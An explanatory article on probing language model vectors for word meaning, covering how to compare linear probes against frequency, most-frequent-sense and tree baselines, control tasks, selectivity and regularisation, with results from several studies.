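# Linear probes compared with frequency and decision-tree baselines as a test of what language models encode about word meaning

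## What a probe is and why its score needs a baseline

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from the text around them. To make each prediction, it turns every word of its input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and recomputes that list many times. No one chose what the individual numbers should stand for. To find out what information they hold, researchers train a probe, a much smaller program that uses the vector to predict something already known about the word, such as its part of speech or which of its senses the sentence calls for. The language model is frozen, meaning that its settings do not change while the probe learns. In *Holmes*, a benchmark built from such probes, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies of what language models have learned about language and found that 74% of them trained classifiers on a model's internal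 vectors.

The score from a probing experiment is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, imagines an experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. For word meaning, the answer depends a good deal on what one could have guessed without the language model. Common words tend to have more senses than rare ones, and an ambiguous word usually appears in its dominant sense, so counts alone can predict some of the answers. The probe's score is therefore compared with that of a baseline, a deliberately simple predictor that is tested on the same items but has less information. One such baseline uses word counts, and another is a decision tree over a few surface features. No single study seems to have compared a linear probe with both on the same words, so the evidence has to come from studies that each made part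 of the comparison.

### How a word becomes a vector

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three language models. One of the words is "mouse", which appears in "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" and "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse".

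*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's first step as a learned lookup table with one vector for each item in its vocabulary, so "mouse" starts with the same vector whether it means the animal or the device. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 64 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Each layer adds information from other words in the sentence and outputs a new vector, so the vectors for the two meanings gradually diverge. The vector a model computes for a word in a particular sentence, at a particular layer, is called a contextual representation, and "mouse" has one for each sentence and layer.

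A word's static embedding, by contrast, is the same in every sentence. Older systems such as word2vec and fastText produce only static embeddings, and the entries in a language model's lookup table are static too. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measures the difference with self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors from many sentences. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so static embeddings score exactly 1, and the score falls as a layer mixes in more context.

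Scott and colleagues measured the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between the paired vectors at every layer. In GPT-2, the average distance for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", was 0.069 in the early layers, 0.215 in the middle ones and 0.167 in the late ones. The two bigger models also peaked in the middle. These distances alone don't show that the models distinguish the senses, because context changes a word's vector even when its sense stays the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, reordering a sentence ("The cat chased the mouse", "The mouse chased the cat") produced a middle-layer distance of 0.223, compared with 0.546 for the ambiguous pairs. All three models also compute a word's vector only from that word and the ones before it, so the vector for "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" cannot reflect the river. Testing whether the vectors differ in sense requires sense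 labels and a way to predict them from the vectors.

### Labels on types and labels on tokens

A word type is a word as a dictionary item, and a word token is one occurrence of it in text. "Mouse" is one type, and the two sentences above contain two tokens of it. Researchers label the meanings of both types and tokens.

The sense of a word in a sentence is a label on a token, usually taken from WordNet, a lexical database that lists numbered senses for each word. The noun "field", for example, has 17. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) used such labels to train a linear probe to identify the senses of ambiguous words from vectors inside BERT, a 12-layer model that uses the context on both sides of a word.

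The number of senses is a label for a word as a whole, rather than for each occurrence of it. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) asked in *Let's Play Mono-Poly* whether BERT's vectors separate words with one sense in WordNet, such as "hotel", from words with several, such as "room", which can mean a chamber, some space or an opportunity.

Human ratings are also labels on types. The best known, concreteness ratings, run from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The large English collection that *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* draws on covers about 40,000 words and expressions, and at least 25 people were asked to judge each one. "Banana" averages 5.0 and "glory" 1.45. *Beyond concreteness* points out that, because the raters saw the words without any sentence, they disagreed sharply over words such as "game" and "side", which have both a concrete and an abstract reading. The average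 for "side" may therefore fit none of its uses very well, and a probe could fail to predict it without missing anything about the word's meaning.

A type label applies to a word rather than to one occurrence of it, so a probe needs one vector per word. A language model produces a separate vector for each occurrence, and often several for a rarer word, because it splits such words into pieces. Researchers usually average the vectors over the pieces and then over sentences. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, found that vectors averaged over 10 sentences did better on lexical tasks than vectors for the word fed in alone, and that using up to 100 sentences improved results little further.

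The fair baseline for a probe depends on whether the labels apply to word types or to individual tokens. If the label is a token's sense, a predictor that is given only the word, such as one using a static embedding, must give the same answer for every token of that word. Its accuracy on a test set therefore can't exceed the share of tokens that carry their word's most common sense in that set. The natural baseline is the most-frequent-sense baseline, which gives every token its word's most common sense, and a probe that clearly beats the limit must have used information from the sentence. A type label is the same in every sentence, so a static vector, or even a single count, could in principle predict it perfectly. The fair baseline for type labels is a predictor that uses simple facts about the word, such as its frequency and length.

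### What 80% can mean

Accuracy is the share of test items that a predictor labels correctly. The accuracy gap is the probe's accuracy minus the baseline's accuracy on the same test items.

Suppose a probe classifies "bank" as the institution or the riverside in 100 new sentences and gets 80 right. If 50 of the sentences are about money and 50 are about rivers, a baseline that always predicts "institution" gets 50 right, 30 fewer than the probe. If 80 are about money and 20 are about rivers, the same baseline also gets 80 right, so the probe's score gives no reason to think it has learned more than which meaning is more common.

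Baseline scores vary about as much on real test sets. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a most-frequent-sense baseline on 4,861 words in context. The baseline got 61.6% on WordNet's fine distinctions, and 76.6% when the same answers were regraded with closely related senses merged into broader concepts. An accuracy of 80% would be about 18 points above the baseline under the first grading and about 3 under the second. Higher accuracy is possible from these sentences, since the best language model tested reached 95.6% on the fine senses when choosing from a list of definitions.

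A probe's score needs a baseline even when the labels are balanced. In Garí Soler and Apidianaki's test, half the words had one sense and half had several, so a constant answer scored 50%. A classifier working from BERT's vectors (strictly, from 45 similarities among ten occurrences of each word) scored 79%, which is 29 points higher. But a classifier given only the logarithm of each word's frequency scored 77%. BERT's lead over that baseline is 2 points, or two or three of the 126 test words. The 29 points therefore mostly measure how much easier the task is than random guessing.

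For ratings, where the label is a number, accuracy gives way to R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true rating, ŷ the predicted rating and ȳ the average of the true ratings. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If a probe predicted 4.5 for "banana" and 2.0 for "glory", its R² on those two words would be about 0.91. On new words R² can be negative, because a probe's predictions can be worse than the average. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed ten language models for 58 properties of words. Shuffling the ratings so that there was nothing to learn gave R² values between −0.58 and −0.01. With the real ratings, vectors taken from sentences gave a median R² 0.106 higher than vectors of the word on its own, so context helps even though the ratings don't depend on it.

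R² measures a probe against a baseline that always predicts the average rating. Like always answering "institution", this baseline ignores word frequency, so the probe's R² should again be compared with that of a predictor that has the frequency counts.

### The three predictors and the inference

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the prediction when the target is a rating, and when the target is one of several labels, the probe computes a sum for each label and picks the label with the largest. A frequency-only baseline predicts from word counts alone. A tree baseline applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a few surface features, such as whether the word occurs more than a million times or is longer than six letters, and the results determine its prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted ensembles are stronger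 versions that combine many such trees. Trees can capture thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum of the same features would miss, so they are a tougher test of how much surface features can predict.

| Predictor | Input for a type label | Input for a token label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The word's vector, usually averaged over several sentences | The vector of that occurrence, at one layer |
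| Frequency-only baseline | How often the word occurs in a large body of text | How often the word carries each label in the training data |
| Tree baseline | A few surface features, such as frequency and length | The same features, possibly with others such as sentence length |

The frequency baseline deliberately gets far fewer inputs than the probe. Each BERT vector has 768 numbers, while the baseline may have only one. The closest published comparison between probes and trees concerns essays rather than words. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) predicted language learners' proficiency from a model's vectors and compared the probes with XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method that had only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

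A probe's win over a baseline is meant to show that the model encodes something about word meaning. For that to follow, the higher score must come from information in the vectors that the baseline's input lacks, and that information must concern meaning. Either condition can fail. For example, if the baseline includes word frequency but not word length, the probe may score higher because the vectors encode length. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the baseline's information as well and measures what the vector adds, provides better evidence for the first condition but does not test the second.

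A high score may also reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the vectors encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Researchers commonly restrict the probe to weighted sums, which helps, but even a linear probe can learn labels word by word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps the vector for "walk" to "verb" and so scores well without learning any grammar. Hewitt and Liang correct for this with selectivity, the score on the real task minus the score on a task with random labels.

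On the defensible reading, "encodes" means only that a linear function of the vector predicts the label on new items better than the baseline does. Belinkov complains that researchers have read good probe scores as signs of a representation's quality, readability or usability, often without defining any of these terms. Beating the baseline also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) treats a high R² from a linear probe as necessary for such use but not sufficient.

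Three confounds can create a gap, hide one or exaggerate it.

- **Word frequency.** Frequency goes along with the labels, since common words have more senses, and also with the vectors, since *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the linear structure of factual relations inside models correlates strongly with how often the terms occur in the training text, so a probe may do well by picking up how common a word is.
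- **Uneven labels.** When one label covers most of the items, a predictor that ignores its input already scores high, and the gap comes to rest on the few items that remain.
- **Differences between training and test data.** A probe can exploit regularities that hold only in the collection it trained on: the average lead of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's probes over the tree baseline was 0.141 on a scale of agreement with a maximum of 1 when training and test essays came from the same mixture, and 0.043 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training.

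## How a linear probe on word representations is trained and checked

Training a linear probe takes little code, and most of the work is choosing the words, sentences and layers that supply its vectors. In a study of 58 word properties, Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the method of extracting vectors affected the results about as much as the choice of language model.

### From words to vectors

Training a probe starts with choosing a word list. The database behind the 58 properties combines dozens of studies and covers between 703 and 79,671 words per property. If each property had its own word list, an apparent difference between two properties might only reflect the different words used. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore kept the properties with the best coverage and picked 9,966 words to maximise the overlap among them.

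Next, each word needs a vector. Write h(w, c) for the vector that a model computes, at some layer, for word w in context c. The study compared three ways of getting one vector e(w) per word:

- isolated: e(w) = h(w, no context)
- template: e(w) = h(w, "What is the meaning of the word w?")
- averaged: e(w) = [h(w, s₁) + … + h(w, s₅₀)] / 50, where s₁ to s₅₀ are sentences containing w, sampled from a large collection of web text

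Isolated words did worst on all 58 properties. Averaging over 50 sentences per word did best, but the template came close with only one. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also reports that, on four semantic tasks, probes scored higher with vectors from whole sentences than with vectors of the word alone.

When each occurrence of a word has its own label, the vectors don't need to be averaged across occurrences. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) fed whole sentences from annotated corpora into 25 language models and took the vector at the position of the word they were studying.

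That position is ambiguous when the model splits a word into pieces. In Li and Subramani's English data, BERT split 7% of the words and GPT-2 split 42%. Li and Subramani kept the last piece's vector, a natural choice for models like GPT-2, where only that vector can reflect the whole word because the last piece comes after all the others. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the pieces' vectors. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) compares both rules with several others, including small networks that learn to combine the pieces.

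It is unclear how much splitting a word into pieces hurts its representation. Li and Subramani tested analogies ("man" is to "king" as "woman" is to what?) on the models' input embeddings, and whole-word vectors did markedly better than averaged pieces. But *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) reports that, among words that BERT splits, its similarity estimates tended to be more accurate for words split into many pieces than for words split into few.

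### Choosing a layer and dividing the data

A model with 40 layers has 40 candidate vectors for each word. Researchers usually divide the labelled items into three parts. They fit a probe at every layer on the training part, pick the layer whose probe does best on the development part, and score that probe on the test part. Picking the layer by its test score would inflate the result. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, using 70% of their words for training and 15% for each of the other parts.

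When few words are available, cross-validation makes better use of them. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words at random, divided them into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until every part had been the test set. Within each training set, they ran a second cross-validation to set the strength of the regularisation, which limits the size of the probe's weights. They repeated everything ten times and averaged the 50 scores.

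### Fitting the weights

For a label such as a word's sense, the standard linear probe is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sums for the labels into probabilities:

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Here h is the word's vector, wₖ holds the weights for label k, and bₖ is a constant. If the sums for an occurrence of "bank" are 2 for the institution and 0 for the riverside, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training looks for the weights that minimise

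−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels yᵢ a low probability. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. No formula gives the best weights directly, so a program approaches them in small steps.

For a rating, the usual choice is ridge regression, which does have an exact solution. Let X be a table with one row per training word, each row being that word's vector, and let y be the list of ratings. After subtracting the averages from both, ridge regression minimises ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², and the solution is

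w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression can also predict labels. Li and Subramani gave each label its own column of ones and zeros, predicted all the columns at once, and took the label with the largest prediction.

Regularisation matters most when the vectors have more dimensions than there are words to learn from. The vectors of Mistral-24B, one of the models in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, have 5,120 numbers, and each probe trained on 3,200 words. With 5,120 unknown weights and only 3,200 equations, there are normally infinitely many sets of weights that reproduce the training ratings exactly. That is true even if someone shuffles the ratings first, so a perfect fit in training is no evidence of anything. The formula also breaks down without λ, because XᵀX then has no inverse. (Logistic regression has its own version of the problem. Once some set of weights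 separates the training labels perfectly, larger weights always lower the first term, and without a penalty they grow forever.)

Adding λI makes the matrix invertible, so there is only one solution. For each direction in the vector space along which the training words vary, ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the weight that an unpenalised fit would give it, where s² is the sum of the words' squared positions along that direction. With λ = 1,000, a direction with s² = 9,000 keeps 90% of its weight and one with s² = 10 keeps about 1%. The probe therefore relies on the directions in which words differ most and mostly ignores those in which they differ little, where an unpenalised fit would fit noise. It will also miss any property that the model stores in a direction along which words differ little.

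The same λ can constrain a probe strongly on one model and weakly on another, because its effect depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies s² by 100. Li and Subramani measured s² values of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They used λ = 0.01 throughout, while Tikhomirova and Wulff chose a λ between 1,000 and 10,000 for each probe. Tuning λ separately for each layer is safer, since otherwise some of the difference between two layers may come from the penalty.

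### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising each word's label. Their probes used representations from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word type a random tag, choosing common tags more often, and used that tag for every token of the type. For example, every "hotel" might be tagged as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, so the best possible score is the share of test tokens whose type also occurs in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

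Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. On the second layer, accuracy on the real tags was slightly lower (96.6%), but selectivity was higher (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer rely on it.

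The control task measures how much the probe can memorise, but the probe may have memorised less on the real task, so 71.2 of the 97.2 points do not necessarily come from memory. Selectivity compares the difficulty of the two tasks, and it can be negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two models for grammatical properties that depend on the rest of the sentence, such as how far a word stands from the one it attaches to. Selectivity was below zero at every stage of the models' training, because the probes could read a word's identity from its vector more easily than its place in the sentence. The vectors still carried information about that place, and the probes read it better as the models' training went on.

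Control tasks lose their original purpose when no word appears in both the training and the test data, because nothing the probe has memorized about the training words helps it predict the random labels of the test words. Datta and colleagues split their data this way and left out control tasks for that reason. Wang and colleagues kept control tasks for their probes of word and phrase frequency. Their control R² was always negative, so selectivity was higher than the probe's actual score.

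### Fifty-eight properties, layer by layer

In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, the control task shuffled the ratings among the words. Each word had one vector, so no test word was ever in the training set. The negative scores on shuffled ratings measure how badly a probe predicts when it has fitted noise. Selectivity is the score on the real ratings minus the score on the shuffled ones, so a negative control score raises it. A probe with an R² of 0.40 on the real ratings and −0.30 on the shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.70, which does not mean that it explains 70% of the variation.

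The main result doesn't depend on this correction. Moving from isolated words to words in context raised the median selectivity by 0.112, almost the same as the gain in plain R².

The results about layers depend more on which score is used. By selectivity, the last layer was never the best for any combination of model and property. Only 0.86% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network for the five decoders (models that read from left to right, like GPT-2), and 7.41% for the five encoders (which use context on both sides, like BERT). By plain R², the share was similar for decoders, at 0.52%, but rose to 29.66% for encoders. So for encoders, much of the evidence against late layers comes from subtracting the score on shuffled ratings. That score must have been less negative in the late layers than in some earlier ones, which lowered the late layers' selectivity by comparison.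 Using the last layer by default is still probably a poor choice, especially in a decoder.

The best layer also depends on the property: selectivity peaked in early layers for frequency and in later layers for concreteness and emotional tone. The peaks were sharp for isolated words, but vectors for words in sentences kept 80 to 90% of their best selectivity through much of the network, so choosing a slightly wrong layer reduces selectivity less when the words come in context.

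### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani trained probes at every layer of their 25 models, in up to six languages, to predict a word's lexeme or its inflection. The lexeme is the dictionary word behind a form, so "walk" and "walked" have the same lexeme label. The inflection is a grammatical form such as plural or past tense, so "walked" and "jumped" have the same inflection label. For the control tasks, they gave each word form a random label.

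Probe accuracy for inflection was above 0.9 at most depths in every language but Turkish, and selectivity was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Lexeme accuracy started high, mostly between 0.8 and 1.0 in English, and then fell with depth, with rare words causing most of the errors. In BERT-Base it fell steadily from 0.86 to 0.51. In Gemma-2-2B it fell from 0.94 to 0.69 in the middle layers, rose to 0.79 and ended at 0.73. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* describes the same dip and partial recovery for probes that identify the input token.

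The paper describes lexeme selectivity as close to zero and takes this to mean that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers. In its tables, however, linear probes for English mostly reached a selectivity of 0.1 to 0.18 in the middle layers. That is still far below the selectivity for inflection, but the design of the task may partly explain the low values. A word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, and in the control task it also determines the random label, so a probe that recognises the form can predict both.

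If every lexeme had one form, predicting the lexeme would amount to naming the form, and the real task would be about as arbitrary as the control. The probe can use what "walk" and "walked" have in common only when several forms share a lexeme, so selectivity can be higher when there are more forms per lexeme. This can be checked by comparing the languages in the study. The table lists the average number of forms per lexeme in each dataset beside the linear probe's scores halfway through Qwen2.5-7B.

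| Language | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme accuracy | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.844 | −0.001 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.811 | 0.104 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.769 | 0.121 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.801 | 0.145 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.834 | 0.218 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.878 | 0.003 |

Accuracy is almost the same for Chinese and Russian, but selectivity is near zero for Chinese and 0.218 for Russian. Chinese selectivity would therefore be near zero whatever the model had learned. The number of forms per lexeme clearly doesn't fully explain selectivity, because Turkish has the most forms but almost no selectivity in this model. A small model trained only on Turkish reached 0.144 in its last layer. The Turkish dataset is by far the smallest, which may contribute to the low selectivity.

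A label can have high selectivity even when the word determines it. An English form usually determines its inflection, for example, and inflection has high selectivity. Thousands of forms share eight inflection labels in a regular way that the vectors reflect, so a probe can learn a rule instead of a list. Li and Subramani mention the much larger number of lexeme labels as a possible explanation for the gap in selectivity between lexeme and inflection. A label such as "has several senses" resembles inflection because many words share its two values, so its selectivity could also be high if the vectors reflect it.

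### Linear and neural probes

Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe. In its simplest form it computes

softmax(W₂ · max(0, W₁h))

where softmax turns the sums into probabilities, as in logistic regression, and the step that replaces negative values with zero lets the probe learn combinations of features that a weighted sum can't express. It also makes memorising easier. On Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, a network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3%, a tenth of a point more than the linear probe, but it also scored 92.8% on the random tags. Its selectivity was 4.5, against 26.0 for the linear probe. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, didn't help. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 at almost no cost in accuracy.

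Li and Subramani saw the same trade-off in newer models. In the middle of BERT-Base, a network with 64 hidden units raised lexeme accuracy from 0.665 to 0.808, but it also raised accuracy on the random labels from 0.531 to 0.739. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, therefore fell by about half. Where a linear probe already does well, a network may add little even to the raw score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares linear probes with networks on simple symbol-tracking tasks. The network raised the score from 0.961 to 0.969 in one model and from 0.804 to 0.852 in another, but it usually did worse than the linear probe in a third group of models.

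Linear probes may still miss some of the information in the vectors. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, Hewitt and Liang's network reached 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%, and networks remained their most accurate probes after tuning for selectivity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure better than linear ones in several languages. If a linear probe fails to beat a baseline, the vectors may lack the information, or they may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

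### Why shuffling cannot reveal a frequency confound

Suppose that people rate common words as more concrete than rare ones, and that a model's vectors encode frequency but not concreteness. A linear probe will still predict the ratings to some extent by using frequency. Shuffling the ratings removes their relationship with both frequency and concreteness, so the probe's score falls sharply. Selectivity is then clearly positive, just as it would be if the vectors encoded concreteness. The check shows that the probe wasn't fitting noise or memorising, but it doesn't show which property the probe was using.

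Ten of the 58 properties in Tikhomirova and Wulff's data are frequency counts, and five more count the documents or passages in which a word appears. Probes for these properties get credit for selectivity in the same way as probes for emotional tone. The paper presents selectivity as a control for several confounds, including correlations with unrelated properties of words, but selectivity doesn't control for those correlations. Tikhomirova and Wulff mostly concede this in the limitations section, noting that frequency, familiarity and the age at which people learn a word are correlated, and that the analysis doesn't fully separate them.

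The confusion is common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that random labels break any genuine relationship between the vectors and the target property, and then treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors genuinely encode that property. But random labels also break spurious relationships, so either kind could produce high selectivity.

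A control task can shuffle labels in a way that preserves a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed, and states from early positions succeed more often than late ones. One of its control tasks shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. A control probe can still learn the success rate of each position, so any advantage the real probe has over it must come from something else. All 50 of the main probes passed this control. On AUROC, a measure of ranking quality where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, their average leads over the control probes were 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models.

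For word ratings, the equivalent would be to sort the words into bands of similar frequency and shuffle the ratings within each band. The control probe could then use frequency as much as the real probe could, except for small differences within a band. Word length and every other property that might be mistaken for meaning would need their own bands.

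## Baselines that use only frequency

Training a predictor only on frequency is a more direct way to measure how much frequency explains. The predictor can use how common each label is overall, how common each label is for a particular word, or how common the word itself is. These three baselines can score very differently on the same data, so a probe that beats one may still lose to another.

### What each baseline counts

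The majority-label baseline gives every test item the most common label in the training data. It ignores the word itself, so it can label words that were not in the training data. If 90% of the words in a dataset have several senses, answering "several" every time scores about 90%. If the labels are balanced, the baseline does no better than guessing.

The word-majority baseline counts how often each word has each label in the training data, then gives every token its word's most common label. When the labels are senses, this is the most-frequent-sense baseline. It does well when each word has the same label most of the time. For a word that never occurred in training, the baseline can use the most common label overall if all words share one set of labels, as they do with parts of speech. Words like "bank" and "mouse" have no senses in common, so when the labels are senses, researchers usually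 turn to a dictionary that lists each word's most frequent sense first.

The log-frequency baseline is a classifier with a single input, the logarithm of the word's count in some large body of text. For two labels, logistic regression fits two numbers, a and b:

p(several senses | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log f(w))))

Here f(w) is the count of word w. If b is positive, the probability passes one half at f = exp(−a/b), so the classifier is a frequency cut-off. With a cut-off of 20 million occurrences, for example, it labels every word above that "several senses" and every rarer word "one sense". It does well when the label correlates with frequency, and it works for words missing from the labelled training data because the counts come from unlabelled text. It can't tell which sense a word has in context, since "bank" has the same count in every sentence.

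When each word type has a single label and no word appears in both the training and test sets, the word-majority baseline has no entry for any test word. It then gives the same predictions as the majority-label baseline, so log frequency is the baseline that a probe needs to outperform.

### One sense or several

Log frequency nearly matched BERT when Garí Soler and Apidianaki classified words as having one sense or several. Their English words came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled words with WordNet senses. They took 418 words with one sense and 418 with several, each occurring at least ten times. They split these into 584 words for training, 126 for development and 126 for testing, with no dictionary word in more than one set.

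A logistic regression predicted whether a word has one sense or several. Its input was either the 45 cosine similarities among the word's vectors in ten random sentences or their average, called the word's self-similarity. The idea is that a word with several senses should have more varied vectors. The classifier received only these measures of spread, not the vectors themselves, so a linear probe on the raw vectors might have scored differently.

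In the English test, BERT scored 0.79, multilingual BERT and log frequency both scored 0.77, and two older models, ELMo and context2vec, scored 0.69 and 0.61. Only BERT scored higher than log frequency, and its lead of 0.02 is too small to establish with 126 test words. If the only baseline had been a constant answer, all four models would have seemed to encode polysemy.

BERT's 0.79 also depends on using all 45 similarities. With the average alone it scored 0.76, just below frequency. The lower figure may be the better guide. If the ten sentences come in no particular order, no pair differs systematically from any other, so the best weights for the 45 similarities are all equal, and equal weights just reproduce the average. The extra inputs would then mainly be chances to fit noise. (Part of the difference may also come from the layers, since the development set favoured the eighth for the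 45 similarities and the tenth for the average.)

On a harder version of the task, BERT did better relative to frequency. Garí Soler and Apidianaki sorted words into four equally large bands: one sense, two or three, four to six, and more than six. The English data had 1,168 training words and 252 test words, and choosing the same band for every word scored 0.25. A classifier using BERT's self-similarity scored 0.49, and one using log frequency scored 0.41. This comparison is unusually even because both classifiers were logistic regressions with one number per word, so each could only divide its scale into intervals, at most one per band.

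They repeated both tasks in French, Spanish and Greek, using word counts from OSCAR, a large multilingual text collection. The table compares the best model's accuracy in each language with that of log frequency.

| Language | One or several: best model | One or several: log frequency | Four bands: best model | Four bands: log frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 (BERT) | 0.77 | 0.49 (BERT) | 0.41 |
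| French | 0.66 (multilingual BERT) | 0.61 | 0.38 (multilingual BERT) | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 0.70 (BETO) | 0.67 | 0.48 (BETO) | 0.41 |
| Greek | 0.70 (Greek BERT) | 0.63 | 0.38 (Greek BERT) | 0.35 |

The best model beats frequency in every language and on both tasks, by 1 to 8 points. Picking the best score favors the models slightly, because each language had at least two models and each model had two kinds of input, while frequency had only one score. The French model Flaubert scored below frequency on both tasks, with 0.58 and 0.29. Frequency was also a weaker predictor outside English, which made it easier to beat. Still, eight small leads are better evidence than BERT's 2-point lead alone, and the study's frequency-balanced comparison tests the same question in another way.

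### How strong the most frequent sense is

*Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense* credits Gale and colleagues (1992) with advocating the most-frequent-sense baseline as the standard for comparison. It tests two versions. One always picks the first sense in WordNet, which lists the most frequent sense first, and the other picks the sense that occurs most often in the training sentences.

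The two versions can disagree, partly because many words have very few sense-labelled examples. *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (2018) counts 226,034 labelled tokens of 22,436 word types in SemCor, but the median type occurs only twice. For at least half of the words, the "most frequent" sense is therefore based on one or two sentences.

A frequency baseline also depends on which texts are counted. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, studied "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation (the root sense) or a belief about what is likely (the epistemic sense). They cite counts from mostly written American English in which 83% of uses of "may" are epistemic and 84% of uses of "must" are root. In a collection of speech to young children, 56% of uses of "may" are root and 65% of uses of "must"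 are epistemic. A baseline with counts from one of these sources would pick the less common sense of both words in the other.

Even so, the baseline is hard to beat. *The Role of Conceptual Relations in Word Sense Disambiguation* reports that the first WordNet sense was right for 70.0% of SemCor's words, compared with 28.5% for a random choice. The 70.0% is probably somewhat too high, because WordNet orders senses partly by their counts in SemCor and, according to the paper, the human labels are biased towards the first sense listed.

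The baseline does a little worse on other texts. In *Improving the Coverage and the Generalization Ability of Neural Word Sense Disambiguation* (2018), its F1 score is between 54.5 and 67.1 on five test sets that use WordNet's fine-grained senses, and 78.9 on one that uses coarser senses. F1 equals accuracy when a system answers every item. One of the paper's neural networks, trained on SemCor, beats the baseline by 3.5 points on one fine-grained set and by 9.2 on another. A single accuracy gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test set.

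### Vectors against the most frequent sense

An early result for BERT showed a similarly modest gain over the frequency baseline. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) averaged BERT's vectors for each sense in SemCor to get one centroid per sense, then gave each test token the sense with the nearest centroid. This is also a linear classifier, because the boundary between two centroids is flat, but its weights come from averaging instead of fitting. It scored 71.1, compared with 64.8 for the most-frequent-sense baseline. Applying a trained linear transformation to the vectors before classification raised the score to 71.5.

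The 6.3-point gap understates the vectors' advantage over the baseline. For words that did not occur in SemCor, the BERT system itself used the most frequent sense, so it could not beat the baseline on them. If such words made up a fifth of the test items, the lead on the remaining items would be 6.3 / 0.8, or 7.9 points.

In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) applied the centroid method to every layer of several newer models. The best, DeBERTa-v3, scored about 71 on SemCor in its seventh and eighth layers, and 90 to 91 on example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English. The test and training sentences came from the same collections. Teglia and colleagues removed words with a single sense and senses with fewer than five examples (ten in a second run), but did not report a most-frequent-sense baseline.

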